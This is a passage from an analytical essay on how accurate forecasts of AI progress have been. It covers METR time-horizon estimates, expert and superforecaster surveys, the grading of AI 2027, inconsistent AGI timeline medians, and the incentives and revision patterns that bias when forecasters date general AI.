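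However, METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. That interval includes the 6.5 hours or so that the old trend would have given by February, so the estimate alone doesn't establish that growth accelerated. METR had few long tasks and often had to guess how long a person would need for them. Cotra, who works at METR, gave other reasons for her conclusion, including that the model at least sometimes solved 14 of the 19 tasks longer than eight hours.

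In August 2026 she reviewed her January forecasts for the year in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). She had given AI systems about an 80% chance of doing each of five tasks by the end of the year, and about a 20% chance for each of five harder ones. By mid-August, systems had completed two of the easier tasks, solving the hardest problem at the 2026 Mathematical Olympiad and finishing a Pokémon game. They could probably also produce a simple visual novel, a story-based game. It was unclear whether they could plan a child's party, and they seemed close to making a coherent four-minute film. Among the harder tasks, she considered that AI had exceeded the mathematics forecast in spirit, although it was doubtful whether it could write up its proofs well enough for a top journal. No system had come close to organising a wedding.

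Cotra judged that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. The counts alone are less striking, since her probabilities implied that AI would complete about four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones by December, and by August it had completed roughly three and one. She also notes that she chose tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which tends to make them easier for AI.

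### Longer horizons

The clearest pattern of damping comes from forecasts that nobody can fully score yet. In April and May 2026 the institute asked its panel about a stricter version of METR's measure, the length of task that a system completes 80% of the time. The best system stood at 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Panellists forecast the best figure for the end of 2026 and the year in which a system would reach eight hours. The medians are in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), and the doubling times follow from them:

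| Group | Forecast for end of 2026 | Implied doubling time in 2026 | Year of eight-hour tasks | Implied doubling time after 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 7 months | 2028 | 10 to 20 months |
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 7 months | 2030 | 29 to 39 months |
| Public | 3 hours | 8 months | 2037 | 7 to 8 years |

For 2026, the experts and superforecasters roughly continued the trend that Cotra described, assuming that the 80% horizon had been growing about as fast as the 50% one. With a more recent doubling time of four months, the extrapolation for December would be about 6.4 hours, and their forecasts were only a little over half of that. Whether the forecasts were damped therefore depends on how much history we use to measure the trend.

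For later years, all three groups expected a sharp slowdown. If the length of tasks AI systems could do doubled every seven months, it would rise from 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 to eight hours in autumn 2027. The median expert expected it to reach eight hours in 2030. The gap between forecast and trend therefore grows with the forecast horizon, which is the pattern Harvey and Reimers used to identify damping.

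This evidence is uncertain because the person with the median answer to one question may not have the median answer to the other. A few panellists may also have expected an obstacle, such as a shortage of money or computing power, and damping is a mistake only if no such slowdown occurs. Still, the superforecasters damped less than the experts, whereas in the 2022 tournament they had expected less progress in AI than the experts did, so neither group consistently expects faster change.

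On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model to its chart, with an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. That passed the public's end-of-year forecast and nearly reached the other two, with more than seven months of the year left. METR can only chart a model some time after a company has built it, so the 1.5-hour baseline may already have been out of date, like the revenue figure in the AI Digest survey.

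### Forecasts that were too fast

People don't always underestimate AI. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI progress speeds up because AI increasingly automates AI research. The group's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compared the scenario's predictions for 2025 with what happened. Overall, the quantities it compared moved about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted.

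In the scenario, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best was 74.5%. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, rather than in June as in the scenario. But its annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly more than the scenario's $18 billion.

Time horizons are harder to grade. The 80% horizon moved at 1.04 times the pace of a typical trajectory from the model behind the scenario, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the authors' original published curve, which contained an error. The pace of AI's effect on research productivity was low mainly because the authors decided they had overestimated the effect at the start, which is an error in the level rather than the trend.

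The authors graded their own predictions, but they don't seem to have been generous. Seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, which grew mostly on schedule. Weighting every prediction equally would have given a mean pace of 0.75 and a median of 0.84. They instead averaged by category so that computing power would not dominate, which produced the lower figure.

*AI 2027* forecast an acceleration, so we shouldn't expect its forecasts to show trend damping. Its errors show that people who know about exponential growth and take it seriously can overestimate progress. Respondents to the AI Digest survey also overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified, and some reasoned that scores rise quickly once a benchmark reaches the steep part of its curve. They overestimated public concern too. The median respondent thought 2% of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the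 country's most important problem, up from about 0.4%, but the actual figure was about 0.6%.

Earlier forecasts were mixed as well. AI Impacts, a research project, surveyed machine-learning researchers in 2016, and Planned Obsolescence reports that they were reasonably well calibrated overall. Progress was slower than they expected in games and robotics, and faster in language. A second survey in 2022 was less accurate. Researchers thought some tasks, such as writing a school history essay, were years away, but ChatGPT and GPT-4 could do them within months. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (2023) mentions a 2021 analysis of 64 resolved AI questions on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, which found weak and inconclusive evidence that forecasters had expected faster progress than occurred.

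Whether AI forecasts were too high or too low therefore depends on the period and the measure. Forecasts from 2021 and 2022 of AI performance in language and mathematics were far too low. It would be misleading to treat them as typical of all AI forecasts, or to add a fixed correction to every new forecast.

### Few outcomes, closely related

Even the consistent errors provide less evidence than they seem to, because one advance can raise many scores at once. In Steinhardt's second contest, GPT-4 set the record on MMLU, and a version of GPT-4 with further training set the record on MATH. Epoch found that scores on the survey's five benchmarks tend to rise together, perhaps because all five reflect the same general ability.

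The four AI outcomes in the 2022 tournament show how much this matters. If they were independent, we could multiply the probabilities in each column. Experts would have given the combination about a 1 in 500 chance and superforecasters about 1 in 32,000, so the results would favour the experts by a factor of about 65. At the other extreme, suppose that any breakthrough that produced the least likely outcome, the Olympiad gold, would also produce the other three. The combination would then be as likely as the gold alone, to which experts gave a probability of 8.6% and superforecasters 2.3%, so the results would favour the experts by a factor of less than four. The true factor is presumably somewhere in between.

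Having many forecasters doesn't solve this problem, because they are all forecasting the same outcome. In the AI Digest survey, 58% of the 80% intervals for revenue contained the result, compared with 87% for SWE-bench Verified. These percentages aren't enough to conclude that people were overconfident about revenue and a little underconfident about software. Had revenue only tripled, many more of the same intervals would have contained it.

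Short-term accuracy also hasn't helped identify whose long-term forecasts to trust. In the 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risks, including risks from AI.

More questions would help, especially if they covered different kinds of progress over different periods. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, recommends frequent tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away, with separate records for machine-learning researchers, superforecasters and prediction markets. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* invited people to take a second AI Digest survey, with questions on benchmarks, revenue, productivity and public opinion. If organisers also recorded a simple extrapolation when each question opened, they could tell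 much more easily whether a low forecast was due to damping or to a trend that later accelerated.

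## Forecasts of when general AI will arrive

An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level. It is usually given as a median year, by which the forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that AI will have reached that level. People who forecast benchmark scores can learn how wrong they were within a year or two. Nobody can yet do this for general AI, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* lists the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses.

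### Why nobody can score the dates

Even if general AI arrived tomorrow, that single outcome would be weak evidence of how well people had forecast it. Someone who gives general AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2050 will get the same Brier score whether or not it does.

People also disagree about whether general AI has already arrived. In October 2026 the publication Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), 22.3% thought it already existed, another 24.3% expected it within two years and 3.9% thought it impossible. The sample is small and may be unrepresentative, but these researchers clearly didn't all mean the same thing by general AI.

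The Forecasting Research Institute avoids this problem by asking when most of its panel will agree that general AI exists. It defines general AI as a commercial system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. In spring 2026, the median expert and the median superforecaster each gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100. If that happens, the experts' median year is 2050 and the superforecasters' is 2047.

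Because the 2050 forecast is conditional, an expert who holds both median views gives general AI only a 40% chance (0.8 × 0.5) of arriving by then. The overall chance reaches 50% only when the conditional chance reaches 62.5% (0.5/0.8). The median expert's conditional chance reaches 75% in 2065, so the unconditional median is around 2057.

The forecasts in *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* are instead conditional on companies developing AI as fast as is technically feasible. If governments or companies slow development, nobody will be able to score the forecasts.

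Researchers can still check whether forecasts are consistent with one another, whether different groups give different dates, and whether forecasters revise their dates sensibly.

### Whether an early date is optimistic

An early forecast for general AI is optimistic only if the forecaster wants it early, whereas a high sales forecast is optimistic for everyone at Ines's firm, because they would all rather sell more kettles. In AI Impacts' latest survey, the median researcher gave a 10% chance that future AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, up from 5% a year before, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). Someone who fears that outcome may prefer a late date, so their optimistic error would be to forecast too late.

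Researchers could ask people how soon they would like general AI to arrive and, separately, how soon they expect it, much as they compared football teams' supporters and detractors. If people who want it soon forecast earlier dates than others who know much the same things, preference would be a reasonable explanation. Researchers can't relabel general AI as they relabelled profits and losses.

The nearest available evidence is ambiguous. In the institute's spring survey, 69.8% of superforecasters, 57.5% of experts and 42.0% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. Superforecasters also gave the earliest forecasts of when AI will complete eight-hour tasks, followed by experts and then the public. Optimism could explain this order, but there are only three groups, and they differ in many other ways. Some people may also expect more benefit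 from AI because they expect it to be more capable.

Wishful thinking does not explain every early forecast. In November 2026, forecasters at the AI Futures Project gave some of the earliest dates anyone has published and, in the same post, called for an industry-wide pause. In 2025 they had moved their dates later, which would be odd if they were choosing alarming dates to support a pause.

### Experts, outsiders and who enters the field

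Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala made the best-known early comparison of experts and outsiders in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012). They examined 95 published predictions of when human-level AI would arrive and reported that experts' dates were indistinguishable from non-experts'. More than a third of the predicted dates were 15 to 25 years after the prediction.

The comparison of experts and non-experts rested on a mistake. Katja Grace of AI Impacts later noticed that the data had no column for whether a person was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column for whether the prediction relied on expert authority, and they agreed that this was an error. An expert who argued from a model of computing power would have been counted as a non-expert.

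AI Impacts sorted predictions from the same collection by occupation instead. Researchers working on general AI gave earlier dates than other AI researchers did, and futurists gave dates about as early as the general AI researchers' dates. AI Impacts thought selection was a likely cause, because people who believe general AI is close have more reason to work on it. It also suspected that people who expect AI soon are more likely to publish a prediction. The collection was not a random sample of any group's opinions, so both comparisons are now mainly of historical interest.

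Preference, selection and incentives could each lead specialists to forecast early dates, but each explanation implies a different test. If preference is the cause, the specialists who most want AI to arrive should give the earliest dates. If the field attracts people who already believed in short timelines, new students should give early dates before they have learned much. If specialists gain money or attention from early dates, they should give later ones when they answer anonymously. No one appears to have run all three tests.

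The 2022 tournament allows a better comparison, because everyone answered the same question. Participants forecast when a single system would pass a two-hour Turing test against determined questioners, answer questions across many fields, solve interview-level programming problems and quickly learn an old Atari game. Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* gives a median of 2060 for superforecasters and 2046 for experts. The median for AI specialists alone was also 2046, but only nine of them answered. Most of the other experts worked on subjects such as nuclear weapons, biological risks or existential risk in general, so the tendency of people who expect AI soon to go into AI research can't fully explain the experts' earlier date. But people who choose to study existential risk may also have expected powerful AI soon.

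Four years later the institute's superforecasters gave a slightly earlier date than its experts. The definitions differ, so we can't compare the years themselves, but specialists don't always give the earliest dates.

Surveys that invite everyone in a field avoid some selection bias. For its latest survey, in December 2024, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published in six leading venues. Portfolio reports that 2,052 replied and 1,580 remained after AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less in these venues.

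### Rewards for an early date

Some incentives favour early dates even among people who don't mind when AI arrives. Suppose a forecasting site asks whether general AI will arrive before 2040. The question can be settled before 2040 only if AI arrives. A forecaster who prefers to be rewarded sooner should therefore care most about doing well if AI arrives early.

Hoga and Lehmann (2026), in *Time preference effects in forecasting*, work out what this does to her best answer under the Brier score. Let p be the chance that the event happens before the deadline, q the chance that it happens early, and r the extra weight she gives to an early reward. She does best by reporting

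(p + q × r) / (1 + q × r)

If she has no preference for early rewards, r is 0 and she should report p. Suppose p is 30%, of which 20 points come from an early arrival, and she values an early reward twice as much as a late one, so r is 1. Her best report is then 0.5/1.2, or about 42%.

Reported dates shift in the same way. Suppose general AI is equally likely to arrive at any time in the next 40 years, so the true median is 20 years away. Under a comparable scoring rule for whole distributions, a forecaster who discounts future rewards at 5% a year would do best by reporting a median of about 11 years.

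Hoga and Lehmann tested whether people respond to this incentive on Metaculus, which awards points when a question resolves. They compared 775 questions that resolved on a fixed date, such as an election day, with 798 about events that could happen at any time before a deadline. They compared the same 202 forecasters on both kinds and weighted the forecasts so that the topics were similar. For events that happened 30% of the time, the average forecast was 32.9% on fixed-date questions and 36.4% on open-ended ones. For events that happened 70% of the time, the averages were about 70% and 79%.

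Forecasters might overestimate how soon things change. Hoga and Lehmann doubt this, because forecasts were too low on a small set of questions that asked whether a change would *not* happen. But someone who overestimates the chance of a war will also underestimate the chance that peace lasts, so the reversed questions rule out a habit of giving high numbers but not a habit of expecting change.

These questions also differ greatly from the question of when general AI will arrive. Half of the forecasts looked no more than 118 days ahead, and about 3% of the open-ended ones concerned AI. In theory the distortion grows with the horizon, but nobody has measured it over decades. The scoring rule also can't explain the dates in AI Impacts' surveys, since nobody scores the respondents. Reputation might have a similar effect on people who forecast in public, because a commentator who correctly predicts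 2028 gets credit much sooner than one who correctly predicts 2060.

The 2022 tournament avoided waiting for outcomes by using reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other skilled forecasters will say, but also rewards agreement. Over the tournament, the standard deviation of superforecasters' dates for advanced AI fell by 38%. They may have persuaded one another or learned what the others were going to answer. Among the nine AI specialists, the standard deviation rose by 35%, but the group is too small for that to mean much.

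### One event, several dates

AI Impacts has asked about two differently worded milestones that are logically almost the same. High-level machine intelligence means that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labour means that every occupation could be fully automated, whether or not employers have automated it. Occupations are made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation, and full automation of labour can't come later than high-level machine intelligence.

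The medians below come from Portfolio and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*:

| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | – | – |
| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 | 105 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

*AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, a summary of the 2023 results, explains that AI Impacts asked some participants one question and the rest the other, so no individual gave inconsistent answers. But the two groups came from the same population, and chance can't plausibly explain gaps this large among so many people. Portfolio reports that the survey's authors don't know why the gap is so wide. Perhaps "every occupation" makes people think of surgeons and judges, and "every task" of things a computer already does.

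The gap always goes the same way, so it isn't added noise in the strict sense. Averaging 1,580 answers does nothing to reduce it, just as averaging across nine planners left their shared bias in place. The two medians for 2024 are 56 years apart, so at least one must be 28 years or more from whatever date the evidence supports. Even when the definition stays the same, different framings can shift estimates by 10 to 15 years, such as asking for the chance of arrival by a given year instead of the year by which arrival has a given chance.

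The same people can also contradict themselves. After the 2022 tournament, the organisers asked participants for the chance of "transformative AI" by 2070, defined as a year in which the world economy grows to more than 115% of its previous peak. They separately asked for the chance of such a year by 2100, from any cause. The second must be at least as likely as the first, because it allows more time and more causes. These are the median answers:

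| Group | Such growth through AI by 2070 | Such growth by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 3.8% | 3% |
| All experts | 16% | 10% |
| AI specialists | 15% | 5% |

Some people in each group must have given the later deadline a lower probability than the earlier one, which is logically impossible, assuming that the same people answered both questions (the numbers who answered match). If nobody had done this, the median for the later deadline would have been at least as high as the median for the earlier one. There was a similar problem with questions that asked whether people agreed with a forecast. About 36% of experts put the chance of general AI by 2070 at 50% or more, but 61% agreed that it would arrive by the end of 2072.

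Forecasts from different surveys are also inconsistent. AI Impacts' respondents expected machines to beat people at every task by 2042. Such machines would meet almost all of the Forecasting Research Institute's definition, which is easier to satisfy because it leaves out physical work. Yet the institute's experts gave later dates, with a conditional median of 2050 and an unconditional median of about 2057.

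Disagreement between forecasters is harder to interpret, because people can hold different views for good reasons. Each forecaster is also very uncertain. In 2022 the superforecasters' median 90% interval for advanced AI ran from 2035 to 2120, so two people with medians 30 years apart might each think the other's date is quite possible.

Some of the spread may also come from forecasters' inconsistency. The institute asked experts and superforecasters twice, nine months apart, how important a technology AI will be by 2040, on a scale that puts electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. Of the 264 who answered both times, 74% stayed within one level of their first answer, 15% moved up by more than a level and 11% moved down by more than a level. Some must have changed their minds in response to news, but it's hard to think of news that should have moved people that far in both directions,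 so some of the movement is probably inconsistency.

### What revisions can reveal

A forecaster who knows which way she will revise her forecast should revise it now. Suppose she gives general AI a 40% chance by 2040. Next year's models may impress her, which would raise her figure to 60%, or disappoint her, which would lower it to 20%. If the two are equally likely, her figure will still be 40% on average, and all is well. If she thinks there's a 75% chance that they will impress her, her expected figure is

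0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 20% = 50%

and she should say 50% today. Sound revisions can be large, but their direction should be unpredictable. People who overreact to the latest models will tend to reverse their revisions later. People who underreact will tend to revise in the same direction again and again, as someone would who damped a trend and kept having to catch up with it.

The rule is exact for probabilities and averages but only approximate for median years. The median also moves later as time passes without AI arriving. If a forecaster gives AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2027 and it doesn't, she can rule out the earliest tenth of her distribution. With no other news, her new median is the date that used to be her 55th percentile (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.50).

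The median date in AI Impacts' surveys has moved earlier three times in a row, by 2, 12 and 5 years. The largest move followed the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. If researchers had overreacted to ChatGPT, we would expect the median to move later in the next survey. It moved earlier again, which looks more like underreaction.

Three revisions in the same direction prove very little, though. If each were equally likely to go either way, all three would match a quarter of the time, and only a run of six or more would have a chance below 5%. Having thousands of respondents doesn't help much, because they all read the same news. The respondents also changed between surveys. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) kept nearly all the earlier questions but recruited from six venues, up from two in the 2022 edition.

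Metaculus forecasts also moved to earlier dates. Hadshar gives the October 2022 medians as 2028 for a weaker definition of general AI and 2040 for a stronger one. By early 2026, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Metaculus forecasts had fallen from about 50 years away to about five years from 2025, even for definitions that included robotics. These forecasters were responding to the same AI models as AI Impacts' respondents, so their shift adds little independent evidence.

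The AI Futures Project revises more often, and its dates have gone both ways:

| When | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2024 | "Intelligence explosion" | Daniel Kokotajlo's median was 2027 |
| April 2025 | "Intelligence explosion" | Kokotajlo's median was 2028 |
| December 2025 | Full automation of coding | 3 to 5 years later than in the previous model |
| August 2026 | AI that replaces human AI researchers | Kokotajlo gave 50% before 2029, slightly earlier than before |
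| November 2026 | AI that replaces human AI researchers | All the authors thought 2027 likely |

The first two entries come from Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, which also explains that the published scenario kept to 2027 because that was still Kokotajlo's single most likely year. According to *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, several newspapers covering the December revision compared the old most likely year with the new median, and so made the change look larger than it was.

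Sound revisions should reverse roughly half the time, so two moves later and two moves earlier are about what one would expect. But the reasons given for the moves suggest overreaction in at least one direction. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the dates moved later largely because the project had become less confident that AI would speed up AI research before it fully automated coding. They moved earlier in November 2026 because of evidence of such a speedup. METR had estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

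Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took this to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, they had put the chance of a factor that large by November below 4%, even in their most aggressive forecast. How far they should revise their forecasts depends on how reliable the new estimate is, and METR said it would not be surprised by an overall speedup anywhere from 1.3 to 3.

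Suppose, with invented figures, that a forecaster had expected a factor of 1.3 with a standard deviation of 0.2, and that the estimate of 1.7 has a standard error of 0.4. Weighting each by its precision gives

(25 × 1.3 + 6.25 × 1.7) / 31.25 = 1.38

so someone who trusted her earlier forecast should barely change it. But a 4% surprise can also be a sign that the earlier forecast came from a bad model. Lifland and colleagues took it that way. They looked for faults in their model and tried several simpler extrapolations, most of which gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

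Others disagreed about whether the revisions were too large or too late. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, worried that some people were now overreacting, but argued that many of the revisions should have come months earlier. In support of the second point, his *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* notes that six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic itself had published an estimate of at least 1.5. If he is right, part of the revision was predictable, which suggests that forecasters had underreacted.

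Naam argues the opposite in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using data from inside OpenAI and Google on how long a task AI can complete in real work. He finds that at OpenAI this length grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. If he is right, the November dates will have to move later again.

### Errors without feedback

People who forecast when general AI will arrive have neither regular patterns nor prompt feedback to learn from. General AI can first arrive only once, perhaps decades after the forecast, and people may still disagree about its definition when it does. Superforecasters have no relevant track record either, because nobody has tested them over such long periods.

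Predictions that resolve sooner are the best substitute. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gave Anthropic's forecast about a 6% chance of coming true and said it would have been better if the company had defined it more precisely and made predictions about the time before then. Forecasts with very early dates will at least provide some evidence soon. Suppose one forecaster gives a milestone a 60% chance of being reached by the end of 2027 and another gives it 10%. If it is reached by then, the result favours the first forecaster by a factor of six. If it isn't, the result favours the second by a factor of only 2.25 (0.9/0.4), so a single missed date should not discredit everyone who thought it likely.

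Of the four errors, there is clear evidence only for noise, and only if noise is defined to include inconsistency. Participants in 2022 gave pairs of probabilities that can't both be right, no matter when AI arrives. We don't know how much of the spread between forecasters is random. The large effect of wording is a separate problem because it is systematic.

The published medians can't be used to test for optimism because they don't come with a record of what respondents hoped for. Adding one survey question about those hopes could fix this.

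Spurious autocorrelation doesn't strictly apply, because a single arrival date is not a series. The closest equivalent is mistaking a temporary burst of progress for a lasting one. Forecasters could plausibly make this mistake, and the AI Futures Project's changes of mind about research speedups may be an example, but AI Impacts' medians show no sign of it.

Trend damping is also plausible. The experts who expect general AI around 2050 also expect the growth of time horizons to slow sharply after 2026, and survey medians have moved steadily towards earlier dates, as they would if forecasters were damping the trend. Damping would make forecast dates too late and the preference for early rewards would make them too early, so the two errors could partly cancel in a forecaster subject to both, and her date alone would not reveal either.
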